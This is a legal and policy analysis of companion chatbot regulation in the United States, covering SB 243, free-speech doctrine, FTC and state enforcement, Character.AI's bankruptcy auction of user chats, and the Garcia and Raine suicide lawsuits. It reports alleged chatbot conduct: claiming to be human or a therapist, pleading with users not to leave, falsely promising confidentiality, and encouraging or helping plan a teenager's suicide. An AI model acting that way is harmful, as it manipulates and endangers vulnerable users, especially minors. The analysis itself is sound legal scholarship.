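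The exclusion is narrow enough to stop most companions from escaping the law, but it gives game makers a reason to prevent characters from discussing mental health. Such a character may keep talking about the game after a player says she wants to die, and SB 243 doesn't require its maker to have a crisis protocol. The game could display a fixed message with a helpline number, separate from the character's dialogue, and the legislature could have made that a condition of the exclusion. The wording also works against serious fiction, because an AI character in a game about depression would lose the exclusion for discussing the game's subject.

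Other states need not follow California. New York's law of October 2026 covers generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists exemptions for customer service, for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and for internal business use, but none for video games. An innkeeper character in a game may therefore be covered by New York's law but not California's. ITIF, which opposes many chatbot restrictions, recommends clear definitions with exemptions, but California's attempt shows how hard these are to write for software that can talk about anything.

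### *Brown* and the protection of chatbot speech

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of certain violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world, so the First Amendment protects them as it protects books. California therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, by showing that it had a compelling reason for the restriction and that the restriction was no broader than necessary. SB 243 defines "video game" in almost the same words as the law the Court struck down.

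California lost largely because its studies found only correlations between violent games and aggression, and the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm to minors. The research on companions would face similar criticism. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users is observational. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger, but it tested adults, and most of the restrictions protect children. A state defending them would have a better case than California had in 2011, but it could still lose under the same standard.

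Whether that standard applies depends on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, argues from *Brown* that many outputs are. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on two other doctrines: that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set alignment objectives and build guardrails. The second argument may work against companies, because a company that claims a persona's words as its own expression will find it harder to disown them when they hurt someone.

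The argument from listeners relies on the rights of a language model's readers, so it doesn't require the model to have rights. *The Listener's First Amendment* discusses a court that refused to hear a free-speech claim for Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. According to the article, the ruling did not settle whether somebody who wanted to hear Blackie had a claim of his own.

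Opponents reply that not all words count as speech. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposal by Stanford law graduates that speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying as he says it. An AI company does not know what output its model will give a particular user, so under this proposal that output would be unprotected. The proposal fits ordinary ideas of authorship but gives little weight to the reader's interest. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, citizens would still lose access to criticism, even though no human had written it.

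Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots get weaker protection because they respond to individual users and are not public squares like social media. This doesn't distinguish them well from the games in *Brown*, since a single-player game also responds to one person in private. Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Brown* is a better starting point because it warns against assuming that new interactive media are the same as old ones. A chatbot that stores a child's secrets and contacts her unprompted is less like a book than any game the Court considered.

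Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in Setzer's case declined at an early stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, and the parties later settled. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, the judge cared less about whether Character.AI resembled a protected medium than about whether its output was expressive. Calling a companion a game may therefore help its maker less than *Brown* suggests. Even if the output were protected, the maker would not be immune from liability, as Lyons (2026) explains in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*. The law can still punish unprotected content, such as defamation.

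### Which rules could survive

By early December 2026, no company or trade group appeared to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court. One reason may be that many of these laws have yet to take effect. WashU Law lists start dates of 1 January 2027 for Oregon and Washington, and 1 July 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska. New York's new law also starts on 1 January. For now, the best evidence of how a challenge might fare comes from disputes over social media laws and other AI laws.

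A notice that the user is talking to AI has the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge, because courts are more lenient when the law requires a company to state a fact about its product. Health warnings are less likely to survive. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about effects on their health (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). The trade association NetChoice has since sued over New York's warning labels (Mion, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, 2026). SB 243 requires a statement that companions may not suit some minors, which is somewhere between a factual notice and a health warning.

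Courts disagree about age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's checks for pornography sites and let Mississippi enforce checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). In June 2026 an appeals court sided with Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a ruling that Techdirt attacks as moral panic. The same month, a judge in Nebraska blocked the state's age verification requirement for social media as a content-based restriction, according to NetChoice's *Court Blocks Nebraska's Digital I.D.-for-Speech Law for Social Media*. An age check on a companion chatbot's explicit mode resembles the Texas law, but a check on an entire general-purpose assistant would also restrict conversations that children can lawfully have.

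China's time limits would probably fail in the United States. Virginia tried a milder version, a one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s. A federal judge temporarily blocked it on 27 February 2026, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). Instead of limiting time, SB 243 requires break reminders for known minors, who remain free to continue. In *Same old playbook, new target*, the free-speech group FIRE objects to time limits and lockouts for chatbots. It also criticises SB 243 for targeting undefined "rewarding" features, but the enacted law contains no such rule.

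It is harder to predict how courts will treat rules on design. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that in August 2026 a California judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech. A companion also reflects its user, but it does so in words, so the same reasoning may not protect rules on what it says. A state could regulate when a companion sends notifications with less legal risk than it could regulate their content.

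New York has taken a legally riskier approach. Its law bars chatbots from suggesting to under-18s that they are real people with emotions or opinions, or that they have an actual relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). These rules address attachment directly, but they also restrict what a character may say. For example, a chatbot playing Romeo for a 16-year-old could hardly stay in character without claiming emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. That could also let a challenger argue that the law is too vague.

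Delay can hurt a challenge to an AI law. When xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nudes, the judge refused an injunction mainly because the company had waited three months, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed in September 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company has also challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, partly on free speech grounds. Neither law is about companion chatbots, and a refusal based on delay does little to settle whether chatbot output is speech.

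### The sample products as games

The sample app looks quite like a game. Its points for daily use could earn it at least a PEGI 7 rating, a limited-time gift would raise that to 12, and an explicit romantic mode should put it in an adult category. It still wouldn't qualify for SB 243's game exclusion, because its persona talks about the user's real life. The maker could launch a separate romance game in which the same persona lives in an invented town and talks only about events there. With reliable filters, that game might qualify, though players could still become deeply attached to the persona.

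| Test | Sample app | Closed romance game with the same persona | Sample assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age rating | App-store rating; PEGI's game criteria if sold as a game | Game rating based on content and, in Europe, purchases and rewards | App-store rating |
| SB 243's video-game exclusion | Unavailable | Possible if the persona cannot leave the game or discuss the listed subjects | Unavailable |
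| New York's October 2026 law | Covered | Probably covered, because it has no game exemption | Probably covered, because it converses on any subject |
| Chinese game rules | Uncertain; points and gifts alone may not make it a game | Licence and play limits, but no complete script to review | Not a game |

The game label does not help the assistant, but its maker could claim free speech protection without it. If courts accept that listeners have a right to receive what chatbots produce, the assistant's advice about a divorce is at least as well protected as the app's fiction, because that right covers information as well as stories.

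## Consumer protection enforcement in the United States

American consumer law forbids unfair or deceptive practices whatever the product, so it would apply to a companion chatbot even if a court classified the chatbot as a game. An enforcer has to prove what a company did and how it affected customers, but not what kind of product it sells. Kentucky could therefore sue the maker of Character.AI in January 2026, when few states had a companion chatbot law. Arizona has accused OpenAI of deception over ChatGPT, which is not sold mainly as a companion.

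The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, in section 5 of the FTC Act. Every state has its own version, which its attorney general enforces. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management*, made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. Many state laws allow penalties for each violation from the start, so a chatbot company facing its first case may be at greater risk from a state than from the FTC.

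### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out the elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. If a company aims its product at children, the FTC considers how an ordinary child would understand the claim. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Companies need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them, and for claims about health or safety that usually means scientific evidence.

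Under the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair even without a false statement if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC counted financial loss and risks to health or safety as substantial injury, but said that emotional impact would not ordinarily be enough. This is a serious obstacle in cases about companion chatbots, because an enforcer would probably have to connect a user's dependence to more tangible harm, such as unwanted spending, lost sleep or self-harm.

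### Claims, pleas and charges

A false safety claim is the easiest case. Suppose a company advertises its companion as safe for teenagers, but its own tests show the model giving them advice on self-harm. Parents would reasonably believe the advertisement, and it would affect whether they allowed the app. A phrase like "a caring friend" may be too vague for anyone to rely on. "Feel less lonely" falls between the two, because researchers can measure loneliness, but controlled tests have so far produced only weak evidence that companions relieve it. That slogan keeps the sample app out of medical device law, but under consumer law the maker may have to show that it is true.

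A chatbot's claim to be human is false, but the enforcer must still show that a reasonable user would believe it. A user in the middle of a role-play probably wouldn't, but one who asks sincerely might. Deception does not depend on intent, so the fact that no employee wrote the sentence matters less here than in device law.

The FTC has brought a case over machine-written messages that imitated people. In 2024, it and the Los Angeles district attorney accused NGL Labs, which makes an anonymous messaging app, of sending teenagers computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew. The company then charged them for hints about the sender. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to under-18s. But NGL allegedly faked the messages deliberately, whereas the maker of a companion chatbot may have tried to stop its model from claiming to be human. The case also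 ended in a settlement, so it sets no binding precedent for companion chatbots.

A chatbot's plea not to leave is harder to classify. If a persona writes "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely" whenever a user says goodbye, a deception claim could fail because most adults know that software wrote it. An unfairness claim fits better, though the company would answer that the user lost only a few minutes and could have closed the app. That defense is weaker if the user is 13, or is an adult who has come to depend on the persona. An enforcer would have a much better case if company records showed that staff had tested the pleas and kept them because they made sessions longer.

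Companies may lawfully charge for intimacy with a chatbot. Violations usually involve hiding the price, renewing a subscription without clear consent or making it hard to cancel. A federal law on online subscriptions addresses all three practices. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing designs that led Fortnite players, including children, to make unwanted purchases. A company that sells gifts for a companion's persona could face a similar claim if a child can charge a parent's card with one tap.

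An enforcer's options are less clear when a chatbot persona becomes affectionate and the company offers to continue for $20 a month only once the user is attached, because the user knows the price and agrees to pay it. The FTC could argue that the company exploited a susceptible customer, which its 1980 statement treats as possibly unfair, but it would have to distinguish this from ordinary persuasive selling.

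### Children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) imposes firmer duties on online services that are directed to children under 13, or whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. Operators must tell parents what they collect and get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. They must also delete the data if a parent asks, and keep it only as long as they need it. The FTC can seek penalties for a first breach.

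A companion chatbot collects a great deal of information about a child through ordinary conversation, so COPPA covers much of the data the product relies on. Under rule changes that companies had to follow from April 2026, an operator generally needs separate parental consent before sharing a child's information with another company. The FTC has said that this requirement covers disclosures for training AI.

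COPPA has two large gaps. First, a general service that asks for a birthdate and accepts a false one may not "actually know" that a user is ten, which gives it little reason to check. An app full of cartoon characters may find it harder to avoid the law, because the FTC can treat it as directed to children whatever age its users enter. Second, COPPA covers only children under 13. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died, so it would not have protected his conversations.

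### The FTC's inquiries

The FTC has mostly questioned chatbot companies rather than sued them. In January 2025 it referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Justice Department, citing possible risks to young users. No public lawsuit appears to have followed.

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they profit from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations. The FTC's selection was almost the opposite of that made by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, because it included the makers of large general assistants and left out those of Chai, Nomi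 and Replika. Character Technologies was the only company that both regulators questioned.

The FTC ordered the companies to answer its questions under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings from the answers. Such studies can take years, during which companion chatbots could change several times. The agency sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

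A separate investigation in 2026 could lead to litigation sooner. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Curi was then the first to report that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026).

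The reported demands would let the FTC compare a company's advertising with its internal safety records, which is how an enforcer would prove many deception claims about a companion chatbot. The demands do not appear to concern emotional attachment.

### The states go to court

The states began with warnings, when the attorneys general of 42 states and two territories wrote to 13 recipients on 25 August 2025 about chatbots that have sexual conversations with children, according to MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025). The recipients included makers of general assistants, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and makers of companion chatbots, such as Chai, Nomi and Replika. Another coalition wrote to the industry later that year about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. The letters had no legal force, but a company that received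 one will find it harder to claim later that it did not know of the risk.

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the case as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state alleges violations of its Consumer Data Protection Act and other state laws, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The data protection act had taken effect only a week earlier, so much of the disputed conduct came before it.

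Kentucky alleges that Character.AI put profit before children's safety, lacked meaningful age checks and effective filters, and exposed children to sexual and drug-related material. It also objects to how the product draws out users' private thoughts and emotions. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Kentucky also accuses the company of collecting data from under-13s without verifiable parental consent, using minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and hiding that use. The company states in its documentation that it trains models on users' interactions, which supports one part of the allegation but does not establish that it broke the law or concealed anything.

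In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, extending state enforcement from a dedicated companion to a general assistant. Eight states followed with coordinated suits on 14 October, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). In its suit, Arizona accuses the company of misleading residents about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

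To prove deception, a state will need to identify a specific statement or omission and show that it would mislead reasonable users or parents. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A state could cite this as evidence that earlier assurances were too strong, while OpenAI could answer that it disclosed the weakness. A state that relies on unfairness instead must show an injury, and it is difficult to establish whether the chatbot caused it.

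These are all still allegations. No court appears to have decided whether Character Technologies or OpenAI violated any state's consumer law. The families' lawsuits haven't produced such a finding either, because the best-known case, over Setzer's death, ended in a settlement.

### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells its assets. If nobody wanted to run the platform, it would shut down. Character Technologies estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash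 in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports, and it cited possible litigation costs among its reasons for filing.

Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company, but states may continue to enforce consumer law. Kentucky can still seek an injunction and a penalty, though it would have to wait with other creditors to collect any money. Large penalties are therefore a weak threat against a companion maker that is already failing.

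Disney made the opening bid in the sale, offering $20 million for a non-exclusive, permanent licence to some of the company's technology. The licence excludes the app and users' chat histories, and the states were more concerned about who would get the rest.

On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that any sale would have to meet nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The conditions included:

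- age checks that do not rely only on a birthdate the user enters
- limits on minors' open-ended chats, and safeguards for users in crisis
- removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers
- no training on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states had negotiated with the company over similar terms but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. Only Kentucky had sued. The other states had spent up to two years investigating and now had about seven weeks to influence a sale.

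The attorneys general made little progress at first. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule their objections to the bidding rules. The standard contract that the company filed on 5 November included none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The contract also excluded investigations by attorneys general from what counted as a material adverse change, so a buyer could not use such an investigation to argue that the business had become less valuable than promised.

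On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the first bidder for the platform, at $10 million. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) found that the proposed agreement neither required the bidder to keep existing privacy protections nor limited its use of the data. The company had asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Judge Shannon approved the bidder after the company disclosed that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

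By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the sale involved chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The assets also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users, so a buyer could learn which users had talked about suicide and how concerned the company had been about them.

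Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI announced that the buyer would no longer receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The states had asked for this exclusion, and the winning bid was still worth more than three times the opening one, so protecting minors' data evidently did not make the platform unsaleable. The court set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company scheduled the closing for about 31 December, subject to the court's approval.

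The exclusion may miss many children. The states say that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults. If a 13-year-old entered a false birthdate and the company never corrected it, her conversations could go to the buyer with the adults' chats. Adults' chats will transfer so that users can continue with the same characters. Some users would welcome that, because they would lose the relationship without their chat histories.

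### What would bind a buyer

Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, although no court had ordered it to. The states told the court that the restriction "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser", and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) makes the same point about the company's other limits on minors.

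The form of the sale adds to the problem because the buyer in a bankruptcy sale like this one acquires the company's assets, not the company itself. Character Technologies asked to sell them "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer receives the app, the brand and the models, but it takes on the old company's obligations only if the contract, the court's order or some other law requires it to. It must obey consumer law and any companion chatbot statute from its first day. Safeguards that went further than those laws require are most at risk. California's SB 243, for example, does not ban minors from open-ended chat, so a new owner could let teenagers there chat with the characters again.

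Smirks and Pangs has said that it is committed to Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. An enforcer could use that statement in a deception case if the company meant it to reassure users and had already planned to abandon those standards. A company that honestly changed its mind a year later and told its users would be much harder to sue for deception.

A settlement with the states could have prevented this difficulty, since such settlements usually bind a company's successors. The court could also attach conditions to its approval of the sale. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several states agreed not to oppose the sale of the bankrupt genetic testing company 23andMe once the buyer accepted safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data. The states said that the November terms for Character.AI would leave the buyer free to ignore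 deletion requests.

Bankruptcy law also protects personal data, but the protection depends on what the company promised. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for trying to sell customer data that it had promised never to share. Congress later restricted such sales when a company's privacy policy forbids them, and provided for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) recounts that Character.AI argued its policy already permitted the transfer of user data. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but the court later ordered the appointment, and Lucy Thomson took up the role on 18 November.

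The states point to other statements in which the company told users it would not sell their personal information. Most users would probably take that to rule out an auction, even if the policy elsewhere allowed a transfer to a new owner. A "therapist" on Character.AI gave an even clearer assurance when two consumer groups tested it, telling them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A bankruptcy court probably wouldn't treat a character's unscripted promise as the company's privacy policy, but a consumer enforcer could reasonably call it misleading.

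Deleting the chats might not remove them from the models. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the chats and the models until it knows how the company trained the models. He cites two FTC orders as precedents. The photo app Everalbum had to destroy models built with users' biometric data, and in 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built with data it had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo app. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from, so a court could at least investigate.

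But both companies had agreed to those orders, and neither had a model as its main product. If Character.AI's main models were trained on unlawfully collected chats, destroying the models could end the service for millions of adults. A court might prefer to order retraining, which would be expensive for a business that was losing millions of dollars a month.

### Fast to file, slow to protect

Consumer law's main advantage is that enforcers can apply it to a new product before a legislature defines companion chatbots. It covers a chatbot's advertising, replies and subscription page. It also protects adults, whom the Australian codes and many newer rules largely leave out.

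Enforcement looks much slower once the investigation before a lawsuit is included. Setzer died in February 2024 and his mother sued that October. Kentucky filed its case almost two years after his death, and nine months later the company was bankrupt. By that time, Character.AI had restricted minors, probably because of private lawsuits, publicity and pressure from regulators.

State laws also vary. Some states forbid unfair practices in general, while others mainly prohibit deception or list specific practices. Their penalties and budgets differ too. Eight states can each ask a different court to impose different safeguards on ChatGPT, and the company may apply the strictest safeguards nationally or do only what each court requires.

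The flexibility of consumer protection law also makes it vague. A maker can understand a duty not to lie about safety, but the FTC Act does not specify how warm a persona may be, how often it may contact a user or when a subscription offer exploits attachment. Settlements give other companies some guidance, but they reflect what one defendant was willing to accept. If enforcers try to set such limits case by case, companies will object that they had no fair warning and may also raise the free speech arguments they use against design rules.

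For now, consumer law can do little about dependence that a company causes while telling the truth and charging a clear price.

### The sample products under consumer law

The sample app's maker should first look for evidence to support its "feel less lonely" claim. A survey of satisfied subscribers would be weak support, since people who felt worse may have cancelled. The maker also needs to review the persona's unprompted messages. "How did the interview go?" is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but "I've been crying since you left" could be an unfair practice if sent to a teenager, especially with an offer to unlock the romantic mode. Gifts and subscriptions need clear prices and real consent.

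The sample assistant makes fewer promises about relationships, so an enforcer has less basis for a case against its maker. Its memory and warm tone are not deceptive, and users who become attached to it may have no consumer claim. The maker's greatest legal risk is over safety. If the maker tells parents that the assistant is suitable for teenagers but knows that its safeguards fail late at night after hours of conversation, it faces the same risk as a companion company that makes the same claim.

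| Conduct | Sample app | Sample assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about benefits or safety | Needs evidence for "feel less lonely" and any safety claim | Exposed if it overstates safety or hides a known weakness |
| Saying it is human | Deceptive if a reasonable user would believe it; role-play makes this harder to judge | Deceptive on the same test, with less role-play to confuse matters |
| Pleas not to leave | Possibly unfair, especially towards children | Same test, but less likely to arise |
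| Paid features | Must make prices, renewals and gifts clear; selling romance is not unlawful in itself | Ordinary subscription rules |
| Data from under-13s | COPPA applies if the app is directed to children or the maker knows their age | Usually applies only if the maker knows their age |

If either company went bankrupt, its users would have the same problem as Character.AI's users. A buyer would probably pay more for the sample app's conversations, because they contain the memories that keep subscribers attached. The sample assistant may hold equally private conversations about divorce or illness, mixed in with recipes and spreadsheets, and its users may be less likely to realise that a buyer would get them.

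## Private lawsuits and product liability

People who say that a chatbot injured them can sue its maker without waiting for a regulator or a new law. Most who have sued have relied on product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Product liability has no separate category for companion chatbots, so the same rules can apply to a dedicated companion app and a general assistant. But a court may have to decide whether the chatbot is a product or a service, and whether the claim is about its design or its words.

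### Product or service, design or words

In most American states, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. Strict liability generally doesn't apply to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts in social media cases have disagreed about whether platforms count as products. In 2023, a California court dismissed a design claim against Facebook because it considered the site more like a service, while a federal judge considered separately whether each platform feature was a product.

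Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

A companion chatbot resembles both the book and the software. If a persona encourages a user to harm himself, the injury comes from words, as it did with the mushroom guide. But nobody at the company wrote those words; the company chose the training, memory and filters that made them more or less likely. Claimants therefore challenge those choices, while companies say the claims are really about speech.

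### What a claimant must prove

According to Baker McKenzie, claimants typically combine design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

Courts use two main tests for design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimants in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on this test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and often require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible. California's version of the second test is more favorable to claimants because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

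Developers may say that they can't identify the part of a model that produced a harmful reply. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how opaque these systems are, and suggests that they may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs. But a claimant can propose a different design without explaining every word the chatbot produces. Kirk and colleagues built colder and warmer versions of a single model for their trial, which suggests that a company can adjust how strongly its chatbot seeks a relationship. Other alternatives, such as ending a conversation when a filter detects a crisis, don't require changing the model.

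In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and could have prevented the injury by giving one. Such a claim is easier to argue for a parent, who might have deleted the app if warned, than for an adult who is attached to the chatbot and already knows its persona is artificial.

A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the injury. Companies that provide services can also be sued for negligence, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would not end most of these cases.

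All three claims require proof of causation. A court may ask whether the chatbot can cause this kind of injury, and then whether it did so here. The claimant doesn't have to show that it was the only cause. But many people who die by suicide were already ill or in distress, and courts have traditionally, with exceptions, treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. Chat logs can show what a persona said before a death, but not what the person would have done without it. Research offers limited help, since Knox and colleagues present most of the causal links they map as hypotheses for others to test.

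### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the app exposed him to sexual conversations and offered characters that claimed to be real people or licensed therapists.

His mental health declined. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts that a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media, and that his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her. The chatbot answered yes, and he died by suicide moments later.

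Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, citing decades of rulings that protected publishers and entertainment companies from similar claims. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a "mountain" of precedent in the company's favour, including cases in which speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its app was a service.

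Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue on 21 May 2025. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no adequate way to report problems. She also found that the company plausibly owed users a duty of care, because it had released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control.

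Google remained in the case because Garcia had alleged that it helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. That could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman worries that under the ruling any developer that licenses its model to another company might face strict liability for the result. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app, according to *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

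The judge allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. Goldman considers this clearly wrong, since strings of words are what people mean by speech. He also rejects the distinction between an app's defects and its expression, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

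His objection is persuasive for a persona said to be too affectionate, since a court could hardly judge that without reading what the persona wrote. It is weak for a missing report button or a badly timed notification, which a court can judge without objecting to any idea. Goldman also argues that the absence of age checks can't be a defect because the Constitution forbids the government to require them online. That argument is much weaker now because the Supreme Court has since upheld such checks for pornography sites.

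The May order did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, because a judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes, and Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, without publishing the terms. So no jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

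### *Raine* and the cases against general assistants

Adam Raine, who had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody stopped the conversations.

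OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The first two points could weaken the case on causation, but a jury might ask why ChatGPT continued the conversation after detecting the danger so often. The terms of use may help OpenAI less, because manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a teenager ignoring the terms.

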